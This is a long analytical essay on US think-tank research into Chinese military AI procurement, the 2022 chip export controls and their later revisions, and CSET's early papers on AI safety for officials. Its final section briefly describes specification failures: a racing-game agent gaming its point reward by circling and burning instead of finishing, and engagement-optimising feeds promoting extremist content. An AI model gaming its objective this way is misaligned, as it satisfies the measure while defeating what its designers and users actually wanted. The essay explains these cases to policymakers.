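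I think this groundwork was worthwhile as training for GovAI's staff, but it didn't supply the missing policy proposals. Detailed rules from 2018 would have been written for much weaker systems, and officials might have had to throw them out. People who had spent years on the underlying questions could write better rules once they saw the systems they were dealing with. But in the same note in which he wrote of years of preparation, Garfinkel said that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply".

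## What did CSET learn about Chinese AI from public documents?

While GovAI worked on general questions about advanced AI, CSET gathered facts about China. Many came from public documents that anyone with good Chinese and a lot of patience could have read. Chinese ministries publish their plans, local officials give interviews about their investments, and the military's public contracts in 2020 covered goods ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

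### Why Washington neglected these documents

American intelligence agencies have traditionally relied on information that only governments can collect. An agency can direct its secret sources at whatever worries policymakers, as CNAS (2021) noted, but it cannot tell foreigners what to publish. CSET argued that, as a result, when the agencies followed foreign science, they concentrated on military matters and paid too little attention to new technologies and economic competition.

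The government had also stopped sharing much of what it did read. Its Foreign Broadcast Information Service used to supply scholars with translations of foreign news. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, complained that people could now read material from the service's successor only on government-approved computers.

China took public sources more seriously. William Hannas, the former CIA analyst on CSET's staff, and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang estimated that China had 100,000 analysts following scientific and technical work abroad, according to CSET. Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, wanted the United States to build its own public-source centre. They pointed out that America had done more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 but now did less than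 a third, so most new science was happening elsewhere. Hannas was still calling for the centre in October 2023, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. (CSET was already doing a small version of this job, so it had every reason to think the job important.)

Public material can reveal a good deal about an army, and computers help people search it. Fortune (2023) described a 2017 government test in which a human team and a computer each searched commercial images for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. Both found 90% of the sites, but the computer took 42 minutes and the people took about 80 times as long.

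### Translating, collecting and counting

CSET made many of its translations free, including one of China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which it posted on its website. An official who had read only press summaries of the plan could check them against the translation. Translations also supported CSET's own reports, since an analyst who quotes an obscure Chinese audit can show readers the passage.

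CSET's analysts graded Chinese documents by what each was useful for. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reliably gives the official position, though its facts may be wrong. A private consultant may get the facts right but does not speak for anyone in power.

CSET also collected purchase notices, research papers and investment data in bulk. It built tools so that other people could do their own counts. One tool, PARAT, tracks companies' AI research and development, according to CSET. CSET now publishes data and tools through its Emerging Technology Observatory, a website whose staff help users with their questions. An official with a narrow question may therefore be able to find a number without waiting for a report.

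### What 343 military contracts showed

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined what the Chinese military was buying, whereas most earlier writing on Chinese military AI had dealt with what the generals hoped to do. The study started with 66,207 notices that military units and state-owned defence companies published between late March and early December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contract awards.

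The authors searched the names of those contracts for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 results. They then read through the results and threw out 180 that had little to do with AI. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, had brought in contracts for military education. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the total, which they sorted by purpose:

| Purpose | Contracts | Example |
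|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | "Self-flying machinery" for the air force |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Software to process text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Automatic test equipment for satellites |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A system for grouping online opinion |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulation service for the Naval Aviation University |
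| Command and control | 15 | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | Automatic detection of targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | |

The sorting was partly guesswork, because a name like "smart management systems" is vague. As a check, the researchers also had an AI research assistant sort the contracts, and on the first run its results differed from theirs half the time. Jeffrey Ding called this a "funny detail" when he recommended the report in his newsletter, according to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021).

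The spending estimate is the weakest part of the study. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI by taking 1.9% of the roughly $86 billion it spends on equipment. They called this a floor, since the most expensive projects are probably secret. But 1.9% is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of the money spent. The AI contracts that listed a price averaged only $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. If the military's other purchases are larger on average, as one would expect of a force that buys ships and missiles, AI's share of the money could be well below 1.9%.

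The evidence on suppliers is better. The contracts named 273 suppliers, of which 166 were private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees. Only 22 of the 273, or 8%, were on the American government's lists of restricted Chinese companies. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was not on the lists, won a contract to supply sensor equipment to a state-owned aerospace group that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military company. A Chinese business directory described Zhongtian Yonghua as mainly a seller of imported instruments, including American ones.

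### The 97 chips

*Harnessed Lightning* was not intended as a study of computer hardware, but it found that the Chinese military was ordering American-designed chips. In June 2022 CSET's *Silicon Twist* followed up, using what appears to be the same collection of records from 2020. It found 24 public contracts for 97 chips useful for training AI. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of the chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made them. CSET found no public order for a high-end AI chip designed by Huawei or any other Chinese company.

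At the time, American export controls on chips for China's military depended largely on who the buyer was and what they wanted the chips for. Such controls work only if the seller or the government can recognise a military buyer, and CSET gave two reasons to think they often couldn't.

The Chinese military bought its chips through vendors. CSET identified seven of them, and none was on an American list of restricted buyers. Probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence. CSET compared restricting vendors to a game of "whack-a-mole", because others could take over if the US government added these seven to its lists.

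The military also bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies. These organisations also buy American chips, and rules on military buyers don't easily reach them. The military could therefore still benefit from American chips even if every reseller were stopped.

CSET concluded that controls on particular users were "likely insufficient". It suggested controlling chips by their technical characteristics, whoever the buyer was, and said this would need the support of allies. It advised against an embargo on all chips, which would alienate partners in the region and damage the American chip industry. A drawback of the proposal is that limits on powerful chips also affect Chinese buyers with no military connection. The US government introduced broadly similar limits in October 2022.

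Ninety-seven chips are far too few to train a large AI model, so they hardly support the headline of Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China’s Path to AI Superiority* (2022). CSET's argument about intermediaries doesn't depend on a large number of chips, because it rests on seven examples of unlisted companies winning military orders for American ones. The apparent lack of Chinese chips is weaker evidence, because the military may buy those under secret contracts.

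Secrecy limits both studies, because about a quarter of the 66,207 notices were confidential or secret and CSET could see little of these beyond their names. Both studies also use the same records, which cover only eight months of one year, so *Silicon Twist* is not independent confirmation of *Harnessed Lightning*. And a contract award notice doesn't prove that the company delivered the goods, or that they worked.

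### Counting the state's investment funds

CSET also studied industrial policy by looking at China's "guidance funds", which governments from the national level down to city districts set up to invest public and outside money in favoured industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) reported 1,741 such funds by early 2020, using a count from Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research firm. The funds aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan (about $1.55 trillion) but had raised only 4.76 trillion.

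Luong and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese documents, including audits and interviews with fund managers, to find out what was happening to the money. Much of it had never reached a project. Cities copied one another's funds, officials avoided risky young companies, and many of the supposedly outside investors were state-owned firms and banks. But some funds worked well. The city of Weifang used one to help a local company build a production line for an eight-speed gearbox it had already developed. The researchers judged the model wasteful but better in some ways than the subsidies that came before it.

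An American official who knew only the target would have thought China was spending more than twice as much as it had raised. Even a summary that CSET posted on its website to promote the study mentioned plans to deploy $1.6 trillion but left out the shortfall.

### China closes its databases

In March 2023 China's internet regulator told data providers to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, academic journals, official statistics and procurement documents, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. The next month Georgetown lost access to parts of CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, including dissertations and conference papers. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), the company database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number, and its competitor Tianyancha stopped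 opening outside mainland China.

CSET may have contributed to these restrictions. Bloomberg summarised a Wall Street Journal report that American think tank studies had alarmed senior Chinese officials and were part of the reason for them. The Journal, citing anonymous sources, singled out *Silicon Twist*. CSET's spokeswoman said CSET had no insight into what had triggered the restrictions. China was also raiding foreign consultancies that spring, and its rules on exporting data dated from the previous September, so it had wider reasons for secrecy.

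Some researchers got around the barriers with software that made them appear to be in China, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao sold material from the closed databases. These methods took time and made it harder for readers to check a study's sources. They could also be dangerous, especially for researchers with family in China, because a newly revised espionage law was vague enough to cover information that was already public.

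CSET said its work continued. In an essay for Time, it warned that shutting out careful researchers would strengthen analysts who exaggerate the Chinese threat. CSET had an interest in saying so, but the guidance funds illustrate the problem. Without Chinese audits and interviews, foreigners would know what the funds set out to do but little about how they failed.

### The newer procurement studies

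CSET continued to collect the purchase notices that the military still published, though these were only some of its purchases. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, over eight times as many as in the 2021 study. They focused on the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, although state-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places.

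Some notices from January to April 2023 were missing, so the authors compared the remaining months of each year. Awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249. (McFaul and colleagues call this an increase of 16%, but it is 20%.)

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined what the military had asked for, drawing on more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They used a language model to help pick out the relevant documents and to translate them, then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. The military wanted software to help commanders make decisions, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and systems to make and detect deepfakes. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggested that the military was experimenting.

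A request shows what a buyer wants, but Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether any of these led to a working system. Readers can also check less of this work than they could of *Harnessed Lightning*, whose raw contract data CSET put online in 2021. In 2026 the requests were no longer on the internet and the researchers considered them sensitive, so they quoted passages without identifying the documents.

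These records soon became evidence in the debate over chip exports. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick wrote in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that hundreds of Chinese military requests since 2023 were for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory requested 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips. Military units also requested models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on American-designed chips. The New York Times found a similar pattern in 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. About 500 of them involved attempts to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware.

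Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, told The Wire China it was "silly" to suggest that the Chinese military relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and said China had more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. The records can't settle this because they show that military units wanted the chips, but not how many they got. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) conceded that some military uses don't need advanced chips and that smuggling will continue, but defended export controls as a way to buy time.

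CSET's researchers became noticeably surer about whether to restrict the Chinese military's access to chips. In 2022 CSET wrote that it was contentious whether the United States should even try to manage that access, and that there were too many unknowns for a confident answer. Four years later McFaul and Bresnick wrote that inaction risked "far graver consequences" than the costs of tighter restrictions. By then they had much more evidence of demand, but they still could not measure how much the chips helped.

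### What could officials use in 2023?

Officials in 2023 had only the earlier studies. These were valuable to someone enforcing export controls because they described how the Chinese military bought its equipment and why a list of banned buyers would miss most of its suppliers. Someone working on limits to American investment in China could learn from the guidance fund study how state money reached private companies. CSET had also identified 35 technological bottlenecks that China faced.

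The procurement data, however, came from 2020, before ChatGPT and the October 2022 chip rules, so it could not show how the Chinese military had responded to either.

CSET reported less about Chinese views on AI safety, and most of what it reported concerned weapons. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, a 2020 CSET study had found Chinese officers and defence engineers worried that AI could make command systems more vulnerable or leave too little time to respond to an attack. In 2021 three Chinese military researchers wrote that fully autonomous weapons seriously challenged humanitarian law. Others in the military thought war would soon be too fast for unaided humans, and military laboratories kept working on automatic target recognition. Another CSET study, which drew on Chinese defence writings, was also about military uses of AI.

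An American diplomat could have used CSET's findings to prepare for talks on military AI. But in 2023 the British government had to decide whether to invite China to its summit on AI safety. It needed to know whether Chinese scientists, companies and regulators took the dangers of frontier AI seriously, which it could not learn from contracts for drones and satellite software.

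## Did think tank research shape the 2022 chip export controls?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. CSET had published a detailed plan for restricting the machines 21 months earlier, and Saif Khan, who wrote it, had since joined the Biden administration. This is CSET's best claim to have changed government policy. But the plan also advised the government to keep selling most chips to China, and the government went against that advice on the most powerful ones.

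### Where China's chip industry was weak

An AI model learns by doing a huge number of similar calculations. According to CSET's *AI Chips*, AI chips do these calculations quickly and efficiently but are worse at other work, and developers need them to build AI on a large scale. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI can withhold advanced chips because they come from a few factories that depend on a few toolmakers. Algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy them from published papers.

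*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, as a key constraint on China. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the machines that China needed for chips with features of 45 nanometres or less.

Just over a year later, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) extended the argument to the whole supply chain, which has more than 1,000 steps. He found further chokepoints in other chipmaking tools, materials, chip design software and licences for existing designs. American companies had 96% of the design software market. China was spending about $15 billion a year on chip subsidies, but most of the early money had gone to factories and chip designers, and only 8% to equipment and materials. Even if the subsidies worked, the new factories would probably still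 need foreign machines.

### What Khan recommended

Khan set three goals, in order. The United States and its allies should first try to slow the building of advanced chip factories in China and, if that failed, to slow Chinese chip design. If either effort worked, China would still have to import its best chips, so the exporting countries could decide who in China received them.

| Goal | What governments could control |
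|---|---|
| Slow factory building | Lithography machines, other chipmaking tools, or both (option 1); materials and the tools to make them (2); design software that supports Chinese factories (3) |
| Slow chip design, as a fallback | Design software and licensed designs (4); the technical data that Chinese software companies need to support the best foreign factories (5) |
| Control access to chips | The chips themselves, including those made abroad with American tools, software or designs (6); designs for Chinese factories to manufacture (7); large purchases of cloud computing (8) |

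The order matters because refusing to sell chips to a country has little effect if it can make its own. On this reasoning, withholding the chipmaking machines preserves the power to withhold chips later.

Controlling lithography alone would be the simplest choice, since a factory that can't get the right lithography machine won't buy the tools that go with it. But the United States made none of the crucial lithography machines and would need the Dutch and Japanese to agree. It could instead control other tools with Japan's help, though Chinese companies were closer to making those themselves. Khan also considered controlling both. If Washington restricted its own companies, it would have "skin in the game" when it asked the Dutch and Japanese to restrict theirs.

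Officials also had to decide how advanced a chip must be before they restricted the tools for making it. Engineers label each generation of chips with a size in nanometres (nm), and each new one fits about twice as many transistors into the same space. Khan compared four possible cut-offs at a time when the best factories were making 5 nm chips and China was making a few at 14 nm:

| Restrict tools for chips at or below | Cost of relying on the older chips, compared with 5 nm | Projected Chinese spending on the affected tools, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
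|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | None | Possibly too limited an effect |

A stricter cut-off would leave China with worse chips, but toolmakers would lose more sales and it would cover tools that China was already learning to make. Khan thought a cut-off of 28 nm or 16 nm would last better than one of 45 nm. He also wanted officials to refuse licences by default, because under the existing case-by-case policy they typically approved them.

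Khan's advice on finished chips was much milder. He recommended that governments refuse to supply the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and anyone working with the military, but broadly allow sales for peaceful commercial use. Private buyers in China were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the Chinese government spent on subsidies. Khan warned that a broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" the American chip industry.

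He proposed that sellers of AI chips report who was buying them and how many. Governments could then impose narrow controls on military users, and on developers whose unsafe or unethical behaviour might start a race to cut corners on safety. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it worried about such races.

### What the government did

The rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), come from the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. They resemble Khan's plan closely on equipment and depart from it on chips:

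| Subject | Khan, January 2021 | Rules, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced Chinese factories | Presume refusal | Presume refusal |
| Factories in China owned by American or allied companies | Exempt them, on conditions | Decide case by case |
| Allies | Act together | Act first and persuade them afterwards |
| The best AI chips | Monitor sales and block dangerous users | Presume refusal for all of China |
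| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them sparingly | Control the best ones if they are going to China |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No control |

Commerce chose roughly the third of Khan's cut-offs for equipment. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, who was in charge of the bureau, gave the limits as 14 nm and below for logic chips, which do calculations, with separate limits for two kinds of memory. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, put the practical limit for logic at 16 nm.

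Khan had advised against controls that one country imposes alone when buyers can go elsewhere. The United States acted before its allies did, but Estevez said that only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list, so the decision was closer to Khan's advice than it might seem. Estevez expected Dutch or Japanese companies to be able to develop rival tools eventually, and wanted a deal with both governments before then.

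The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the equipment was outside American export law. Estevez said he was targeting the people who make decisions and work on the production lines, not "the billing clerk".

The limit on AI chips departed most from Khan's advice. CSIS attributed it to the failure of narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but shell companies kept buying them, and one of the centres built new supercomputers with the banned chips. Commerce also argued that China's policy of joining civilian and military industry made it hard to tell what a product was for. CSET's "Silicon Twist" had reached a similar conclusion from military contracts in June 2022.

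The government justified the controls by citing Chinese weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. It did not adopt Khan's idea of using chip controls against unsafe AI developers. It also left out his proposal for cloud computing, and Chinese companies could still rent computing power they could no longer buy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* pointed out.

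### Testing the A100

The Bureau of Industry and Security required an export licence for any chip that met two criteria. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.

Officials seem to have set the thresholds just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the chip performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying either figure, in trillions, by the number of bits gives 4,992. (The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the rule ignores those.) The chip exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it meets both thresholds, exceeding the first by 4% and matching the second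 exactly.

The second test multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number processed, so the limit in operations per second depends on the size of the numbers. CSIS gave the limit as 300 trillion, which is right for 16-bit numbers, but the limit for 8-bit numbers would be 600 trillion.

Officials included the data-exchange test to cover chips designed to work together in data centres while exempting those in games consoles. The test also made the controls easy for Nvidia to avoid. The company offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. A chip needed a licence only if it met both the calculation-speed and data-exchange thresholds, so the A800 could calculate as fast as the A100 and still be sold without one. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed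 the data-exchange limit.

Nvidia had expected $400 million in sales to China in a single quarter when the government first told it to stop, according to Fortune (2023). It later made the H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100.

Commerce closed this gap in October 2023. The new test used both total processing performance and "performance density", roughly the processing performance per square millimetre of chip. Export Compliance Daily reported that a chip with a performance score between 2,400 and 4,800 could now fall under the controls if its density was 1.6 or more. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 could also be covered if it was denser. The density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling several small, powerful chips instead of one large one.

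### From CSET to the White House

The fullest account of how the rules came about is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Khan and Jason Matheny had joined the administration, as had Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had co-written CSET's work on chips. They and other recruits worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them as they began turning their ideas into a plan to limit China's access to chipmaking tools, to which they later added AI chips.

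Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Gregory Allen of CSIS named CSET and the National Security Commission on AI as the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

This is good evidence, but it consists of testimony and job moves. When Bureau of Industry and Security officials explained their reasons, they cited the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment and earlier Commerce rules, but no think tank. Many of the officials who gave this testimony spoke anonymously, and people who worked on a famous policy may well exaggerate their part in it. Allen, at least, credited institutions other than his own.

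Khan published his plan in January 2021, the month Biden took office. The Wire China reported that the new recruits had orders to start on equipment controls "as early as the transition", so somebody senior probably wanted such controls before the plan came out. Khan had been publishing on the subject since 2019, and his earlier work may have influenced that person. But it is at least as likely that the incoming team hired people from CSET because it already agreed with them.

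"Silicon Twist" is less likely than Khan's plan to have shaped the controls. It recommended something close to the eventual limit on chips, but Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before the paper appeared. Its evidence could still have helped officials defend the limit or adjust the details.

Khan and Estevez used a similar phrase, but this is weak evidence of a connection between them. Estevez told his audience in October 2022 that Washington had shown it had "skin in the game", which is a common expression, and he said he had been hearing this from the allies.

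In an earlier piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, the former government employee Eric Slesinger guessed at how the controls were made. He wrote that he had no inside knowledge of the team, but imagined a small group with White House protection, outside experts and a talent for pushing things through other departments. The later reporting agrees with much of this, but he also imagined that the team moved very fast, and the staff spent almost two years on the controls.

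### Who else wanted the controls?

The US government already knew from the Cold War that machines could be worth withholding from rivals, so it didn't need a think tank to suggest the idea. The United States and its partners had kept advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes the scandal that followed when Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines.

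Donald Trump's first administration had also created much of the legal basis for the controls. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. This hurt Huawei less than officials had promised, because companies said that goods that weren't shipped from America weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made anywhere with American technology. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, complied. The 2022 controls applied the same rule to all of China.

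Trump's officials had also pressed the Netherlands over lithography. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew a licence for the Dutch company ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. Khan wanted to build on that decision by having the Netherlands and Japan restrict the next most advanced machines too.

The National Security Commission on AI recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report to Congress. Chris McGuire, who led research there before joining the administration, told The Wire China that his colleagues at the commission had seen a chokepoint and that Trump had shown the government "had the regulatory tools". The commission was linked to CSET through Matheny, who was a commissioner and ran CSET.

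Biden, Sullivan and Estevez had the power to decide on the controls, and none of them came from CSET. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow, but his instruction on economic and technological competition with China more generally was "Go for the jugular", according to four people who knew of it. Sullivan said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips. Estevez had spent his career at the Pentagon and told CNAS that letting an adversary use American technology went against his instincts.

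Events determined the timing of the controls. Officials wanted to impose them before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a chip Nvidia was about to produce in quantity. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. A former official said this made the controls more urgent but did not prompt them.

CSET's influence is most plausible in the design of the equipment controls. It had worked out which tools mattered, where to set the cut-off and whom to exempt, and several of the people who did this work were available when a new administration needed them. Without Khan and Chhabra, the government would probably still have restricted chip technology, given what the Trump administration had already done, but it might have taken longer or designed the restrictions less carefully. The evidence that CSET influenced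 the China-wide chip limit is much weaker, because its main report on the subject recommended something else. Khan helped design that limit once he was in government, so either he changed his mind or his superiors wanted more than he had recommended.

### How much compute would AI need?

In January 2022 CSET published a study that casts doubt on one reason for caring so much about chips. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, observed that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, which is a doubling every five months. They argued that growth at this rate could not last long and might already be slowing, partly because training was expensive and AI chips were in limited supply.

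Some arithmetic shows why they expected cost to be a problem. If training a model cost $10 million in 2020 and computing never got cheaper, six more years of growth at the same rate would raise the cost to about $216 billion. Computing would have to get cheaper extremely fast for companies to still be able to afford it.

Lohn and Musser were right about the immediate future, at least by CSET's own account. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that the compute used for the largest models was still growing in the early 2020s, but more slowly than before. The summary also suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, which now looks less accurate. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, companies now train and run chatbots on thousands of AI chips and are trying to produce chips in unprecedented quantities.

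Developers got around the limits that Lohn and Musser described partly by spending more. Epoch AI, in an analysis that IAPS cites, attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33% to training for longer and 27% to better chips. A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips can therefore partly make up for it by buying more of the second-best, unless export controls cover those too.

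CSET also came to question how much governments could achieve by controlling compute. Its *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI* drew on the survey of AI researchers that had pointed to people as the main resource, and cast doubt on compute as an all-purpose policy tool. Officials who had read only Khan would have missed this. It does not contradict him, because compute can be a poor tool for governing AI in general and still be the input that China finds hardest to replace.

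### The rules after 2022

In January 2023 Sullivan invited his Dutch and Japanese counterparts to Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to restrict their own toolmakers. Their rules were weaker than the American ones, and the three governments kept arguing about which machines to cover and who could repair those already in China. Also in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the American rules to Macau.

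The October 2023 revision banned the A800 and H800 and covered the foreign offices of Chinese companies. Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip about as good as the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and the three other departments involved refused. In December 2024 the government restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and extended its controls on equipment made abroad, with exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan. A month later it published a three-tier system for selling AI chips to the rest of the world. This was partly a response to fears that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

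Trump's second administration cancelled the three tiers in May 2025. It also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, had argued in *The H20 Problem* that H20 sales broke the existing rules on supercomputers. Shortly after the paper was published, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told the company the same thing. But by August the administration had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, described the deal as redefining American export control policy. Former officials objected that the government had always denied using the controls as leverage in negotiations.

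The government still tightened some controls. At the end of August 2025 it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send equipment to their own factories in China. But the National Security Council had closed the technology office that helped design the controls, and Commerce had lost at least 30% of its staff for export policy and licences, according to The Wire China. CSET's influence had depended heavily on its former staff working in such offices.

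### Have the controls worked?

In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez argued that the controls have worked because Chinese developers now have to link together larger numbers of worse chips, use worse software, and pay more for chips and power. He also argued that selling to China would not keep it dependent, because Chinese companies learn a technology, undercut its foreign makers and take over the market.

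Critics reply that the controls speed this process up, since customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Chinese chipmakers instead. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that America should keep advanced AI technology from China's military. But its *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) calls cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Nvidia, which has an obvious financial interest, says the controls enriched Huawei and achieved nothing.

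Khan himself had made a version of this argument in 2021, when he advised against broad limits on chips. CSIS responded at the time that extra customers would help Chinese chip designers only if someone could make their chips. The rest of the package barred foreign factories from making the best ones and denied Chinese factories the tools to do so. The argument for the chip limit therefore depends on the equipment controls working.

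The equipment controls had loopholes. A year after the rules came out, ChinaTalk's editor wrote that the remaining ones had let Chinese companies make strategically significant advances in manufacturing. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributed some of the gaps to officials' reliance on fixed technical criteria, as with the A800. Enforcement was also thinly staffed. In 2022 Estevez had one export control officer in Beijing, though he said the officer had the whole government behind him.

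Nvidia's sales partly support both sides. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, so the controls did not end the trade. But China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, which is roughly what one would expect if Chinese buyers were getting fewer and weaker chips than they wanted.

In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its next chip, the B300, with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, who had moved from GovAI to RAND, calculated that even a half-speed B300 would outperform the H100. Khan said unlimited sales of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could buy more of them. CSET's researchers were still calling for tighter limits in April 2026.

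Much of the disagreement depends on how many good chips China can make itself, and Trump administration officials have given different answers. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Refusing to sell American chips leaves Chinese developers short of compute if Lutnick was right, but mostly costs Nvidia sales if Chinese factories can supply the home market and have chips left over.

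## What had officials been told about AI safety before ChatGPT?

Between December 2020 and December 2021, CSET also published several papers for non-technical officials on why AI systems fail, how people attack them and how propagandists might use them. Researchers in Britain had been writing about some of the same dangers since 2018.

Most of these papers dealt with machine learning, in which a computer picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers can show that an aircraft's control system is extremely unlikely to fail, but CSET explained in the overview to its AI safety series that nobody could give such a guarantee for machine learning. CSET used "AI safety" to mean the technical work of making these systems reliable, and sorted the problems into robustness, specification and assurance.

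### Taxis, résumés and ambulances

A robust system stays within safe limits when conditions are unfamiliar. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagined a company that teaches its driverless taxis to slow down when they detect a human face near the windscreen. The taxis brake when engineers step in front of them on a test track. Then advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour go up on city buses, the taxis mistake his picture for a pedestrian, and their sudden stops cause thousands of collisions. The scenario drew on a real case in which a face in a bus advertisement fooled a Chinese AI system.

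Specification means telling a system what you want it to do, which is hard because the designer has to turn the wish into something a computer can measure. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, separated what the designer wants, what the designer actually asks for, and what the system then does. Amazon, for example, wanted software to pick out strong job applicants. It trained the software on the résumés of people it had already hired, so in effect it asked for applicants who resembled them. The software then gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It had done what its designers asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. (It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.)

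Some AI systems follow their instructions in absurd ways. A boat in a racing game, rewarded for points, kept circling a harbour and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Engineers usually catch such behaviour in testing. Rudner and Toner thought officials should worry more about mistakes that emerge slowly or only at large scale. For example, social media companies designed their software to keep users engaged, and it learned to show some of them extremist material.

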